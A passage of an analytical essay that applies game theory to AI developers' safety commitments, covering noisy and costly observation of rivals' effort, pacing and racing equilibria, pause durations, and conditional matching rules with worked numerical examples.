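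Two papers bear on whether the reply holds beyond two isolated firms. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) allows many leaders and followers, and finds that for almost all payoffs, at least one outcome from the game with perfect observation approximately survives when the noise is small. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of games in which this fails because the payoff from a commitment depends on prices that other parties set. AI developers buy chips and cloud capacity at prices set by others, so this exception might matter for them.

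### Doubt about what kind of firm the leader is

In Bagwell's model, the follower is so sure of the leader's plan that it ignores evidence of what the leader did. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) gives the leader private information, such as its own costs. When the follower's observation is only slightly noisy, every equilibrium is then close to the outcome under perfect observation, except possibly over a range where leaders with different private information act alike.

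In the two-level game, suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that safety work is so expensive for A that A would choose 2 whatever happened, and a 10 percent chance that A's founders would insist on 4. Otherwise, A has the payoffs in the table. Reports are still wrong 5 percent of the time.

B now follows the report whichever level it expects an ordinary A to choose. If B expects 4, a low report reduces the chance that A chose 4 to 32 percent, and B chooses 2. If B expects 2, a high report raises the chance that A chose 4 to 68 percent, and B chooses 3. An ordinary A therefore earns 4.85 on average from choosing 4 and 4.1 from choosing 2, so it chooses 4. This is the only equilibrium, and neither player randomises in it.

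Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think almost any real situation involves some doubt of this sort, since a follower is rarely certain of the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality. They conclude that the results showing commitment to be fragile are themselves fragile. That seems right for AI developers, whose motives outsiders constantly argue about. But the doubt has to be large enough relative to the noise. In this example, each 10 percent doubt is large enough because it exceeds the 5 percent error rate. If 15 percent of reports were wrong, B could again attribute a low report to error, and the simultaneous outcome would again be an equilibrium.

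### When the follower has to pay to look

Some information about a rival is accurate but expensive. B might have to assign engineers to test A's models, or pay analysts to estimate A's computing budget. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) models a follower that can pay a fee to see the leader's choice perfectly and otherwise sees nothing. If nobody randomises, the follower never pays, however small the fee, because it already knows what the leader will choose, and the leader's advantage disappears.

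Randomising can again restore the value of commitment. Suppose the fee for looking in the two-level game is 0.05. In one equilibrium, the leader chooses 4 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise. The follower looks half the time and otherwise assumes the leader chose 4. Looking saves the follower 0.5 when the leader chose 2, which happens one time in ten, so the average saving equals the fee. If the leader always chose 4, the follower would have no reason to look. The leader earns the full 5 in this equilibrium.

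This remedy requires the leader to have a few separate options. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, show that it fails in contests where effort can take any value. However likely the leader thinks it is to be checked, one level of effort gives it the highest expected payoff, so it has no reason to mix that level with others, even though it would like to be unpredictable. The follower can work out that level without seeing it, so it won't pay to look.

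The same reasoning applies to the worked example when effort is continuous. At $c = 0.5$, any observation fee, however small, returns both firms' effort to 2 and the leader's payoff to 4. It also applies to racing speed. In the earlier contest with prizes worth 2 and 1, total speed fell from 0.667 to 0.5 when the laggard held back first. If the front-runner must pay anything to learn how far the laggard has slowed, total speed returns to 0.667. Morgan and Várdy prove that this still holds when firms choose their own timing and can see for free whether a rival has moved, but must pay to see how much effort it has made.

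Morgan and Vardy (2013) extended the finding to many standard games, including price competition and games with indirect commitments. A safety testing facility built in advance would be an indirect commitment. They also found that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, for example if they choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. A follower then has a reason to check what the leader did, because the leader might have made a mistake.

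The fee weakens the leader's advantage much less when the follower can see results instead of effort. Morgan and Várdy compare contests with tournaments, in which each side's output is its effort plus luck and the higher output wins. A long jumper, for example, sees how far a rival jumped but not how hard the rival tried. Because luck affects the distance, seeing it is useful even to someone who could predict the effort exactly. So if the fee is small enough, the follower pays it and the leader keeps its full advantage.

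A rival can buy access to a released AI model and test it for dangerous behaviour. The results depend partly on luck, since the same amount of safety work may succeed with one model and fail with another. If B's best response depends on how safe A's model turned out to be, B has a reason to run those tests even if it could guess A's budget. Morgan and Várdy's proof concerns races for a prize, but by analogy it suggests that a leader should direct rivals' attention to how its models perform.

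### Which kinds of evidence protect a commitment

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also consider a follower that sees the leader's choice perfectly with some probability and otherwise sees nothing, while the leader doesn't know which will happen. Unlike a follower who faces a fee, this one does not decide whether to look. In the two-level game, there is an equilibrium without randomising in which the leader chooses 4 if the probability is at least one half, and it is the only equilibrium if the probability exceeds two-thirds. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's own example, about output, leadership requires a probability of at least three-quarters.

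With continuous effort, the leader's commitment grows smoothly with its chance of being seen. If that chance is $q$, the leader in the worked example at $c = 0.5$ chooses

$$s_i = \frac{6 + 2q}{3 - q}$$

which rises from 2 when it is never seen to 4 when it always is. At $q = 0.5$ it chooses 2.8 and earns 4.64, so it keeps nearly two-thirds of the gain from leading. An occasional clear view, such as a leak or an employee who changes companies, can therefore do more for a commitment than a constant view that is slightly blurred.

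The direction of the errors also matters. Bagwell's result assumes that either choice could produce any report. Suppose instead that an auditor never falsely reports a shortfall, but catches a real one only 60 percent of the time. A leader that chooses 4 always gets a clean report, and the follower responds with 3. A leader that secretly drops to 2 has a 60 percent chance of being reported, and because the follower knows the report must be true, it then chooses 2. Cheating earns the leader 4.8 on average, less than the 5 it earns by keeping its commitment.

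The commitment holds without any randomising, and would do so at any detection rate of at least one half. Both firms choosing 2 remains an equilibrium, so the auditor makes the commitment possible but does not guarantee it. If the auditor were 99 percent accurate but made mistakes in both directions, there would be no equilibrium in which the commitment holds without randomising. To support a pledge, then, it may be more important that the leader cannot dismiss a finding of a breach as a mistake than that the auditor has a high average accuracy.

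### What outsiders can see of a lab's safety effort

Rivals see some parts of an AI developer's safety effort far better than others. In the table, a *system card* is the report a developer publishes about a model's tests and known risks.

| Part of the effort | What rivals can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | The text and any changes to it | Whether staff follow it under pressure |
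| System card | The tests the developer chose to report, and their results | Tests it left out, and how hard it looked for faults |
| Outside audit | The auditor's published findings | Anything the auditor could not examine |
| Delay of a release | The release date | Whether the time went into safety or into finishing the product |
| Compute for safety work | Only what the developer reports | The true share, and what the developer counts as safety |
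| Models used only inside the company | Very little | Their capabilities, tests and safeguards |

The documents in the upper rows are quick to read, but they are imperfect evidence of the expensive effort in the lower rows. If A announces that a fifth of its compute will go to safety, B can read the announcement in a minute and still not know whether it is true. Compute is especially hard to judge because the same training run may make a model both safer and more useful to customers. Internal models are even harder to judge, since rivals may not learn what such a model can do until it reaches the market months later.

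Missing documents are ambiguous too. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, it said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. A rival could not tell from the missing card how much testing OpenAI had done. In the two-level game, this is a low report with an innocent explanation, which a follower can ignore.

Disclosure laws can make the visible evidence more reliable. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to report on their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Falsely claiming high effort therefore carries legal as well as reputational risk, although the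 penalty is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

The law does not make developers disclose what share of their compute goes to safety. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, but the public-records law does not cover those reports, so the state learns something about internal models that rivals do not. This may help the state enforce the law, but a follower cannot match a safety effort it has not seen.

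Evaluators who work inside a company, as Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to allow, could see more of what the right-hand column of the table lists. How much that helps a commitment would depend on whether they can report a shortfall publicly without the company's consent. If they need its approval to publish, their silence may mean either that they found nothing wrong or that the company withheld the finding, so rivals would be no more certain than before.

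If a developer wants its rivals to match its commitment, what it commits to matters as much as the amount. A pledge not to release a model until a named outside group has completed a published set of tests is easier for rivals to check than a pledge to spend a certain amount. But the developer may then put its money into what rivals can verify and neglect work that reduces the risk more.

### When a clearer view makes things worse

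So far, visibility has helped because the follower's effort rises with the leader's. When efforts are substitutes, a follower that sees the leader do less will do more. A self-interested leader therefore does less, which at $c = -0.5$ cuts total effort from 1.33 to 1. This strategy fails if the follower cannot see the leader's choice, so in this case hiding it makes the public safer.

A leader that values safety for its own sake has a similar reason to keep its effort quiet. At the same slope, when the leader made an effort of 2, its rival cut its own effort from 0.67 to zero, leaving a total of 2. If the rival hadn't noticed, the total would have been 2.67. But keeping quiet has a drawback when the effort is research, because other companies can't use a safety method until someone publishes it.

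Checking a rival's safety effort can also reveal how capable its systems are. An inspector who confirms that A spends a tenth of its compute on safety may have to establish how much compute A has. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) examines what happens when two competitors learn about each other's capability. They compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but each may cut corners on safety to win if they discover that they are close.

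Whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous depends on how much a small lead improves a developer's chance of winning. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the developer with even the slightest lead is certain to win, and the race can be more dangerous when capabilities are public than when each developer knows only its own. Emery and colleagues find that this holds only when small leads are close to decisive. When luck matters more, public knowledge is often safer, because most competitors spend more on safety and only those that are nearly level still race hard. Inspections of closely matched developers would therefore do better to confirm that each has kept its safety pledge without publishing how advanced its AI is.

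## Does the commitment hold when both sides can revise their choices?

Once the follower has responded, a leader that can still change its effort usually wants to. In the worked example at $c = 0.5$, cutting back from 4 to 2.5 raises the leader's payoff from 5 to 6.125 as long as the follower stays at 3. But if the follower can revise too, it cuts its effort to 2.25, and the leader earns about 4.4, less than the 5 it earned before cutting back. The leader then moves to 2.125 and the follower to about 2.06, and both efforts fall towards 2, the level in the simultaneous game, where each firm earns 4.

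Suppose the firms choose their efforts once a year, and both drop to 2 permanently if the leader ever falls below 4. By reneging, the leader gains 1.125 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. It keeps its commitment if it values next year's payoff at least 53 percent as much as this year's. Ordinary discounting would not push a firm below that level, but a leader that sees more than a 47 percent chance of the race ending within the year would cut its effort now.

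A known end date is worse, because the leader will cut back in the final year whatever has happened before, and the follower, expecting this, will choose 2. The leader therefore gains nothing by keeping its commitment in the second-to-last year, so it cuts back in that year too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the arrangement fails from the start.

The threat of losing the follower's effort helps keep a leader committed only if the follower matches. At $c = 0$, a leader that has gone to 2 on principle can return to 1 and recover the profit it gave up, without any response from its rival. Its commitment then depends on its own convictions or on something outside the game, such as a contract or a law.

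At $c = -0.5$, where the leader wants to commit to doing nothing, the public is better off if the leader cannot bind itself. Once both firms can revise their choices, their efforts return to 0.67 each.

### Effort already spent and restraint still promised

A developer can go back on a promise to spend more next year, but it cannot take back the compute it has used on a safety test or a method it has published. Adding a second period to the worked example shows how much this matters. Each firm puts in some effort, sees what the other has put in, and can then add to its own effort but not withdraw any. Payoffs depend on the totals.

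The leader can commit to more safety work but not to less, because it can add effort later but cannot withdraw it. At $c = 0.5$, the leader puts in 4 at the start. It would later prefer 2.5, but the effort is already spent, so the follower can safely choose 3. At $c = -0.5$, the leader puts in nothing at the start. If the follower then supplied 1, the leader would want to add 0.5, and nothing would prevent it. The follower expects this, and both firms end up at 0.67.

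This result is derived from the worked example, but it agrees with the general theory. Romano and Yildirim (2005), in *On the endogeneity of Cournot-Nash and Stackelberg equilibria*, study games in which players build up their actions over two periods. When people contribute to a common cause, Romano and Yildirim find that a leader who can contribute again will do so, which restores the simultaneous outcome. When two firms sell complementary products, the leader wants to produce more than it would in the simultaneous game, and producing that amount credibly commits the leader to it.

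Garth Saloner showed in 1987 that when Cournot's two firms, which sell the same product, have two production periods, the equilibria include a range of outputs between the one in which the first firm leads and the one in which the second does. The two spring owners sell 4 each in the simultaneous game, and 6 and 3 when one leads. If the first produces 5 in the first period and the second produces 3.5, neither wants to change. The first owner would like to produce 6 if that made his rival cut back to 3, but his rival has already produced 3.5 and can't undo it.

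Early effort by the follower doesn't create such an obstacle in safety, because the leader wants its rival to do more and the rival can always add effort. If both developers have already put in 2 at $c = 0.5$, the leader can still raise its effort to 4, and the follower will add 1 more.

Capability accumulates too, which makes racing easier to commit to than restraint. In the earlier contest with prizes worth 2 and 1, the laggard gained by committing to a speed of 0.125, because the front-runner then slowed to 0.375. But if the laggard can add effort later, its best response to 0.375 is about 0.24. The front-runner expects this, so total speed returns from 0.5 to 0.667. If the front-runner instead puts in 1 before the laggard has spent anything, the laggard gives up, and the commitment holds because the front-runner cannot take its effort back.

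A firm can end a pause in capability work on any day, as Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge in 2026 illustrates. Next year's safety budget is also only a promise, though it is a promise to do more rather than to hold back. A developer could make a pause harder to reverse by giving up the means to race, for example by selling chips or letting an option on a data centre lapse. It would then need months to resume, and a rival could see it preparing to do so.

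### When both firms can change speed at any time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the *frontier* is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparedness, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Only when the frontier is above the threshold do the firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. This risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up, because the dangerous systems still exist.

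A firm with capability $A_i$ and a rival at $A_j$ earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. Its own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both raises it. Development itself costs nothing, and the firms cannot make the threshold move faster.

In the *pacing strategy*, what a firm does depends on its position:

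- A laggard races until it catches up.
- A front-runner may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or the laggard catches up. If it reaches the threshold first, it advances with it while the laggard closes the gap.
- Level firms race while they are below the threshold, advance with it once they reach it, and pause if they are slightly above it. If they are too far above it, they race on, because waiting would cost too much growth and expose them to the hazard for too long.

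So the front-runner gives up its lead. Meanwhile, the laggard has good reason to race, because it adds nothing to the risk as long as it stays behind the frontier. If it slowed down, waiting would also become less attractive to the front-runner.

Suppose the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ a year whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Let profits grow by 0.10 a year when both firms race, with $g = 0.5$ and a discount rate of 0.15. If two level firms both pace along the threshold, profits grow by 0.05 a year without risk, and each firm is worth

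$$\frac{1}{0.15 - 0.05} = 10$$

times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow twice as fast but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so each is worth $1/(0.05 + \lambda)$. Joint pacing beats joint racing only when the hazard exceeds 0.05 a year.

We also need separate values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to work out what happens when only one firm paces. We use $\alpha = 0.14$ and $\beta = 0.04$, which are illustrative, like the other numbers.

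| Hazard a year | Each firm if both pace | Each firm if both race | Racing firm if only its rival paces | Pacing firm if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 5.0 |

The general boundaries are $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, here 0.05 and 0.07. A firm that paces gives up a speed of $1-g$ and so loses growth at the rate $(1-g)\alpha$. It recovers $(1-g)\beta$ if its rival also paces, and nothing if it paces alone.

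When the hazard of disaster is below 0.05 a year, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races from a tie gets at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does, and that payoff is more than it would get from pacing. Even at a hazard of 0.04 a year, which gives a 33 percent chance of disaster within ten years, two profit-seeking firms would race.

Between 0.05 and 0.07, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At 0.06, each firm only slightly prefers joint pacing, which gives it a payoff of 10 rather than 9.1. The public has far more at stake, because joint pacing avoids the 45 percent chance of disaster within ten years that comes with joint racing.

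An irrevocable promise to pace would backfire in this middle range. If A could never speed up again, B would race and earn 11.1, leaving A with 5.6. B paces only because A can resume racing, the same freedom that destroyed the leader's commitment in the one-off game. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also gives a version in which both firms pace until either one races, after which both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, this arrangement sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing.

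Above 0.07, B would rather pace than race even against a rival that never retaliates, so A's irrevocable promise would work. Racing in every situation also stops being an equilibrium, because a firm that is strictly ahead controls the frontier and gains by holding it at the threshold for a while, even if its rival keeps racing. When the firms are level, neither can do this, because a firm that slows down alone leaves the frontier to its rival.

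A front-runner that slows down alone may lose only a little. In one numerical case in the middle range, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a front-runner on the threshold a value of 0.3448 if it races and 0.3396, or 1.5 percent less, if it paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing. A firm with even a modest concern for the public might accept that loss, although the added safety lasts only until the rival catches up.

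Pausing alone can also guarantee a firm a minimum payoff, whatever equilibrium the two are in. When A pauses on the threshold, B controls the frontier. A disaster would end B's profits too, so B has reason to be cautious, and its caution protects A. The proof applies this reasoning repeatedly, starting from the racing payoff, which each firm can always secure later on. Because that payoff is secure, A can guarantee itself something better now by pausing and relying on B's caution. B can use A's improved guarantee in the same way at a still earlier point, and the guarantees rise towards a limit. Any equilibrium must give both firms a payoff at least as high as that limit, which restricts how much risk they can run by any given date.

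The result requires $g$ above one half and a discount rate above $\alpha$, so it doesn't quite cover the example, where $g$ is exactly one half. If the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than $\alpha$, the firms can also cooperate by taking turns developing above the threshold, which benefits them more than pacing but exposes everyone to the danger.

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because keeping to the threshold then means giving up less growth. At $g = 0.8$ the two boundaries in the example would fall to 0.02 and 0.028. A leader that speeds up safety research for the whole industry could therefore make mutual restraint possible at a hazard where the firms would otherwise race.

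### When rivals learn about progress late

The threat to resume racing deters a rival only if the other firm can detect the rival's progress in time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that each firm keeps its newest AI model internal for a fixed lag $L$ before release. Until release, the AI model earns nothing, is assumed to pose no risk, and is invisible to the other firm. A firm that races secretly can therefore build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before the other firm responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

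In the example with a hazard of 0.06, secret racing is worth $11.1 - 2.0\,e^{-0.09L}$ times current profit, where $L$ is the lag in years. With no lag this is 9.1, the value of joint racing. It reaches 10, the value of pacing, at a lag of 6.6 years, so pacing is unsustainable at longer lags. The longest tolerable lag shrinks as the hazard nears the lower boundary of 0.05, to 2.8 years at 0.055 and about one year at 0.052. Below 0.05 no lag is tolerable, and above 0.07 any lag is.

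These lags look long because the example grows slowly. If profits, discounting and the hazard all ran ten times as fast, the 6.6-year lag would shrink to eight months. A company that keeps its best models internal for months could then make restraint impossible to sustain, even if both firms wanted it. Letting outside evaluators report on internal models would shorten the lag. The disclosing company would also benefit, because its rival would have less reason to race.

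In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop but never restart. The danger comes only from developing further, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither develops past the point where a firm would no longer gain by advancing further than a rival that has stopped. Because stopping is permanent and visible, a firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too.

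If the news travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses profit to a rival that is still advancing and also faces the added danger. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. In an example with a hazard rate of 1 per year (a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year), the average delay must be at least 15 years. Shorter delays rule out endless racing there, but each firm still prefers the other to stop first, and both may advance somewhat past the safe stopping point while they wait.

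Faster news can also do harm if each firm suspects that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh compare having one firm stop first, in the hope that its rival follows, with having both stop on an agreed date. Faster news helps when one firm stops first, because a sensible rival follows sooner. But it undermines an agreed date, because each firm can keep going past the date, with little to lose, until it has confirmed that the other stopped.

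In the same case, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is the sensible kind. Stopping on an agreed date works if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, and stopping first works if it takes less than about seven months. Between those two delays, every equilibrium has both firms racing until disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore remove one way of stopping before it makes the other possible. Firms would be willing to stop with so little trust only because the assumed hazard is enormous.

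### How long a front-runner can pause

A front-runner that plans to resume racing if nobody follows needs to know how long it can wait. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries rather than two companies, with one six months behind the other. If the leading country halts, the other catches up after 12 months.

The 12 months is an assumption that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project and builds into the model. The laggard advances through its own research, at speed $a$, and by picking up the front-runner's methods, which closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap $G$ each month. If its own research speed is constant, it catches up with a halted front-runner after

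$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. Copying slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. A pause can therefore outlast the six-month lead, provided the laggard depends heavily on copying.

Gan works backwards from the assumed 12 months to find how much of the laggard's initial progress has to come from copying. In the full calibration, the share is 81 percent. With constant research speeds, it would be 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the true share.

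A laggard that is six months behind but has as much compute as the front-runner would catch up in 4.4 months. Companies that buy similar chips in the same market probably resemble this case more than the 12-month one. The front-runner's advantage also shrinks if both sides pause, because compute keeps growing. A laggard that secretly resumes after a one-year joint pause would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that resumes after two years would need 5.7 months.

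Slowing down is safer for the front-runner than halting. It stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the laggard does through its own research. In this calibration, that takes less than 1 percent of the front-runner's compute, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If the front-runner uses half a percent and puts a quarter of its compute into safety, the laggard overtakes it after about 20 months. Even when the front-runner stays ahead by slowing down, its lead still shrinks, leaving less time for any later pause.

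The front-runner can also be overtaken and still win. If it waits for 36 months while the laggard advances throughout, the front-runner reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because the laggard has nobody to copy once it is ahead and its own research is slow. The 12-month limit matters most if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance for military use.

A joint pause can last only for a limited time because the lead erodes. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it advances secretly without a response. A country caught in time gets 1.0, because the other resumes too. Advancing secretly is therefore worse than pausing if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent. As the catch-up time shrinks, keeping the chance that high requires more intensive monitoring, and neither country will spend more on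 monitoring than it gains from the pause. Under the assumed costs, the required monitoring reaches that limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, in month 19 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 32, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same AI Futures Project estimate to limit delay, allowing a front-runner to reach each level of capability up to 12 months late. The model includes no rival that could respond to the delay, so the paper takes the 12 months as given and examines what a lab could do with them.

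One policy is to put all compute into safety research first and then follow the original development path a year late. Because compute quadruples in a year, the lab can repeat that path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half, and use some of the rest for more safety research. In the scenario, a version of this policy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. But customers would receive nothing in the first two years, and few companies could survive that.

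The plan depends on how productive safety research is. Even if the lab devotes all its compute to safety, it needs at least 17.2 months of learning at the assumed productivity to bring the final system's hazard under the paper's monthly ceiling. Development can last at most 30 months, so if research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

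A front-runner that uses a pause in this way can resume at any time, but it keeps what it has learned about safety, much as firms in the two-period example could not withdraw their effort. If it spends the pause serving more customers instead, it keeps only the safety gains from its usual research.

### When the laggard draws level

Pausing also changes the laggard's position, which affects how careful the laggard is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rival states, models a race in which each side's knowledge grows by chance through three levels. In every period, a state can deploy the technology or wait. The most capable version it can build gives it the best chance of winning, but a weaker version, which it understands better, carries a lower risk of disaster. At the third level, the technology is safe. A disaster lowers each side's payoff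 by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by $e$, which is less than 1 and measures the enmity between the two sides.

In one of the draft's numerical cases, a laggard at the first level faces a front-runner at the second. The laggard's only version causes a disaster 11 percent of the time, but once the laggard catches up, it can deploy a version of the same capability with a 1 percent risk. If losing is very bad for the laggard and the riskier version has a fair chance of winning, the laggard deploys that version while behind but chooses the safer one after catching up. In that case, the front-runner reduces the overall risk by letting the laggard catch up.

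If enmity is moderate, or the crude version is unlikely to succeed, the laggard waits while it is behind and deploys only after catching up, so a pause by the front-runner brings the danger closer. At very low enmity, neither side deploys before the technology is safe. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for certain ranges of the other risks and of the speed of progress. Companies probably mind losing to each other less than hostile states do, which would put them nearer the moderate case, although a start-up facing bankruptcy might gamble like a desperate state.

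Safety research can change the laggard's choice too. At an enmity of 0.3, with a front-runner and a laggard at the start, both deploy their most capable versions whenever the risk per attempt is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard holds back, and above 20 percent the front-runner does too. A discovery that lowers the risk from just over 20 percent to just under 17 would therefore lead both to deploy early and raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share such work until it reduces the risk by much more. A front-runner that spends its pause on safety research thus has reason to consider when to publish as well as how much to learn.

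## Can a conditional commitment do better than a fixed one?

So far the leader has committed to a level of effort, such as a budget or a speed. It could instead commit to a rule that sets its effort once it knows what its rival has done. For example, rather than promising to spend a tenth of its compute on safety, it could promise to spend as much on safety as its rival does. The leader still commits first under a rule, but it spends after its rival. The leader now matches the follower, which is the reverse of earlier sections.

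AI companies have made both fixed and conditional commitments. Anthropic pledged "unilaterally" to admit outside evaluators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and OpenAI said it would follow. But both companies' proposals for slowing development depended on what other companies and governments did, as do clauses in some companies' safety policies.

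### One-for-one matching in the worked example

At $c = 0$, a fixed commitment does not change the follower's effort, which stays at 1. Suppose instead that the leader commits to matching the follower's effort. Each unit the follower adds then brings a second unit from the leader, so it is worth 2 to the follower instead of 1. The follower's payoff from an effort of $s$ is $2s - s^2/2$, which is highest at $s = 2$. Both firms make an effort of 2 and earn 2 each.

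At $c = -0.5$, the follower's payoff under the same rule is $2s - s^2$, which is highest at 1.

| Slope $c$ | Leader commits to | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | its best fixed level | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | one-for-one matching | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | its best fixed level | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | one-for-one matching | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

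The rule helps most where a fixed commitment did harm. At $c = -0.5$, it raises total effort from 1 to 2 and doubles the follower's payoff.

But the leader earns 1 either way, so it has no selfish reason to match one for one at $c = -0.5$. It earns most by matching half of the follower's effort. The follower still chooses 1 and the leader does 0.5, so the leader earns 1.125 and the follower 0.75. At $c = 0$, the leader would match 78 percent of the follower's effort, earning 2.20 while the follower earns 1.59. A profit-seeking leader would therefore offer a matching rule, though a less generous one than the public would like.

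### Matching contributions to a shared good

Economists have studied such rules as a way to pay for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute. In Guttman's *Understanding Collective Action* (1978), contributors first announce the rates at which they will match one another, then choose their own contributions. Guttman predicted that identical, perfectly informed contributors could provide an efficient amount without coercion, so that nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

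Guttman's result requires every contributor to be able to keep its promise. Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, asked what happens when only one of them can. Their model has two countries, but it also applies to two firms that fund shared safety research. Suppose each firm has a budget of 12, and its payoff is total safety spending multiplied by the money it keeps. This payoff ranks outcomes as their model does when both value safety equally. The firms' efforts are substitutes, since each firm cuts its own safety spending by half a unit for every unit the other adds.

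| Commitment | Leader spends | Follower spends | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simultaneous game) | 4 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| Leader fixes its level | 0 | 6 | 72 | 36 |
| Leader sets a matching rate, here 50% | 3 | 6 | 81 | 54 |
| Both match one for one | 6 | 6 | 72 | 72 |
| Threshold offer; leader spends nothing if refused | 3 | 9 | 108 | 36 |
| Threshold offer; simultaneous game if refused | 5.33 | 6.67 | 80 | 64 |

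When the leader alone sets a matching rate, total spending rises from 8 to 9, but the follower ends up worse off than with no commitment. The leader stops making its original contribution of 4 and pays only the 3 it owes under the rule. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (Buchholz, Cornes and colleagues, 2014) shows that this harm to the follower occurs whenever both keep contributing. It also shows that both are better off if the leader keeps up its original contribution and matches only what the follower adds beyond its own original contribution. With the numbers above, if the leader keeps spending 4 and matches everything beyond the follower's first 4, the follower spends 6 and both earn 72.

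In a threshold offer, the leader promises to spend a set amount if the follower spends at least a set amount, and otherwise falls back on something less. Boadway and colleagues find that the total is efficient whatever the fallback, but the fallback determines how the gains are divided. A leader that can commit to spending nothing after a refusal can push the follower's share up to 9 of the 12 units. If a refusal only returns both firms to the simultaneous game, the leader earns 80, slightly less than under the matching rate.

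A threshold also needs simpler evidence than a matching rate, because the leader has to establish only whether the follower reached it. In the worked example at $c = 0$, the leader could promise an effort of 2 if the follower's effort reaches 2, and an effort of 1 otherwise. The follower earns 2 by accepting and 1.5 by refusing, so it accepts.

### What the rule needs in order to work

The rule works only if the follower believes it. Once the follower has chosen 2 at $c = 0$, the leader would earn 2.5 by doing 1 instead of the promised 2, which is 0.5 more than it would earn by keeping its word. Guttman (1982), in *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action*, relies on the two sides dealing with each other repeatedly to prevent this, because a leader that reneges will not be believed the next time. If the follower then stays at 1, the leader loses 0.5 in each later year. The leader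 therefore keeps its word if next year's payoff is worth at least half as much to it as this year's. As with a fixed commitment, this protection disappears when the race has a known end.

The leader also has to measure the follower's effort, because under a conditional rule the leader's spending depends on the follower's. Under a fixed commitment, the follower only had to see what the leader did. A follower that could do 1 while appearing to do 2 would earn 2.5 and leave the leader worse off. Guttman notes that contributors need to know one another's contributions, matching rates and preferences, and suggests that an intermediary could collect this information and organise the matching. An industry body with access to companies' accounts could do this for AI developers.

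A conditional commitment may not work if it covers only one kind of safety work. Boadway and colleagues consider two public goods that the parties fund one after the other, with a rule that covers only the first. If both parties still contribute to the second, they adjust those later contributions, which cancels the rule's effect. For example, a leader could match its rival's spending on model testing and lose the whole effect if the rival then spends less on shared research.

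The leader also needs time to respond. If there is a 40 percent chance that the race ends before the leader has matched, the leader matches each unit the follower adds with only 0.6 units on average. At $c = 0$ the follower then chooses 1.6 instead of 2. If the leader matched in quarterly instalments, less of the follower's effort would be unmatched at any moment.

Guttman also warns that the follower might reply with an offer of its own, because the firm that makes the offer usually gains more than the firm that accepts it. If both firms promise only to do as much as the other, any common level satisfies both promises, including zero. Boadway and colleagues find a similar collapse when both matching rates are very high, though they set this case aside because it requires each side to expect unstable outcomes.

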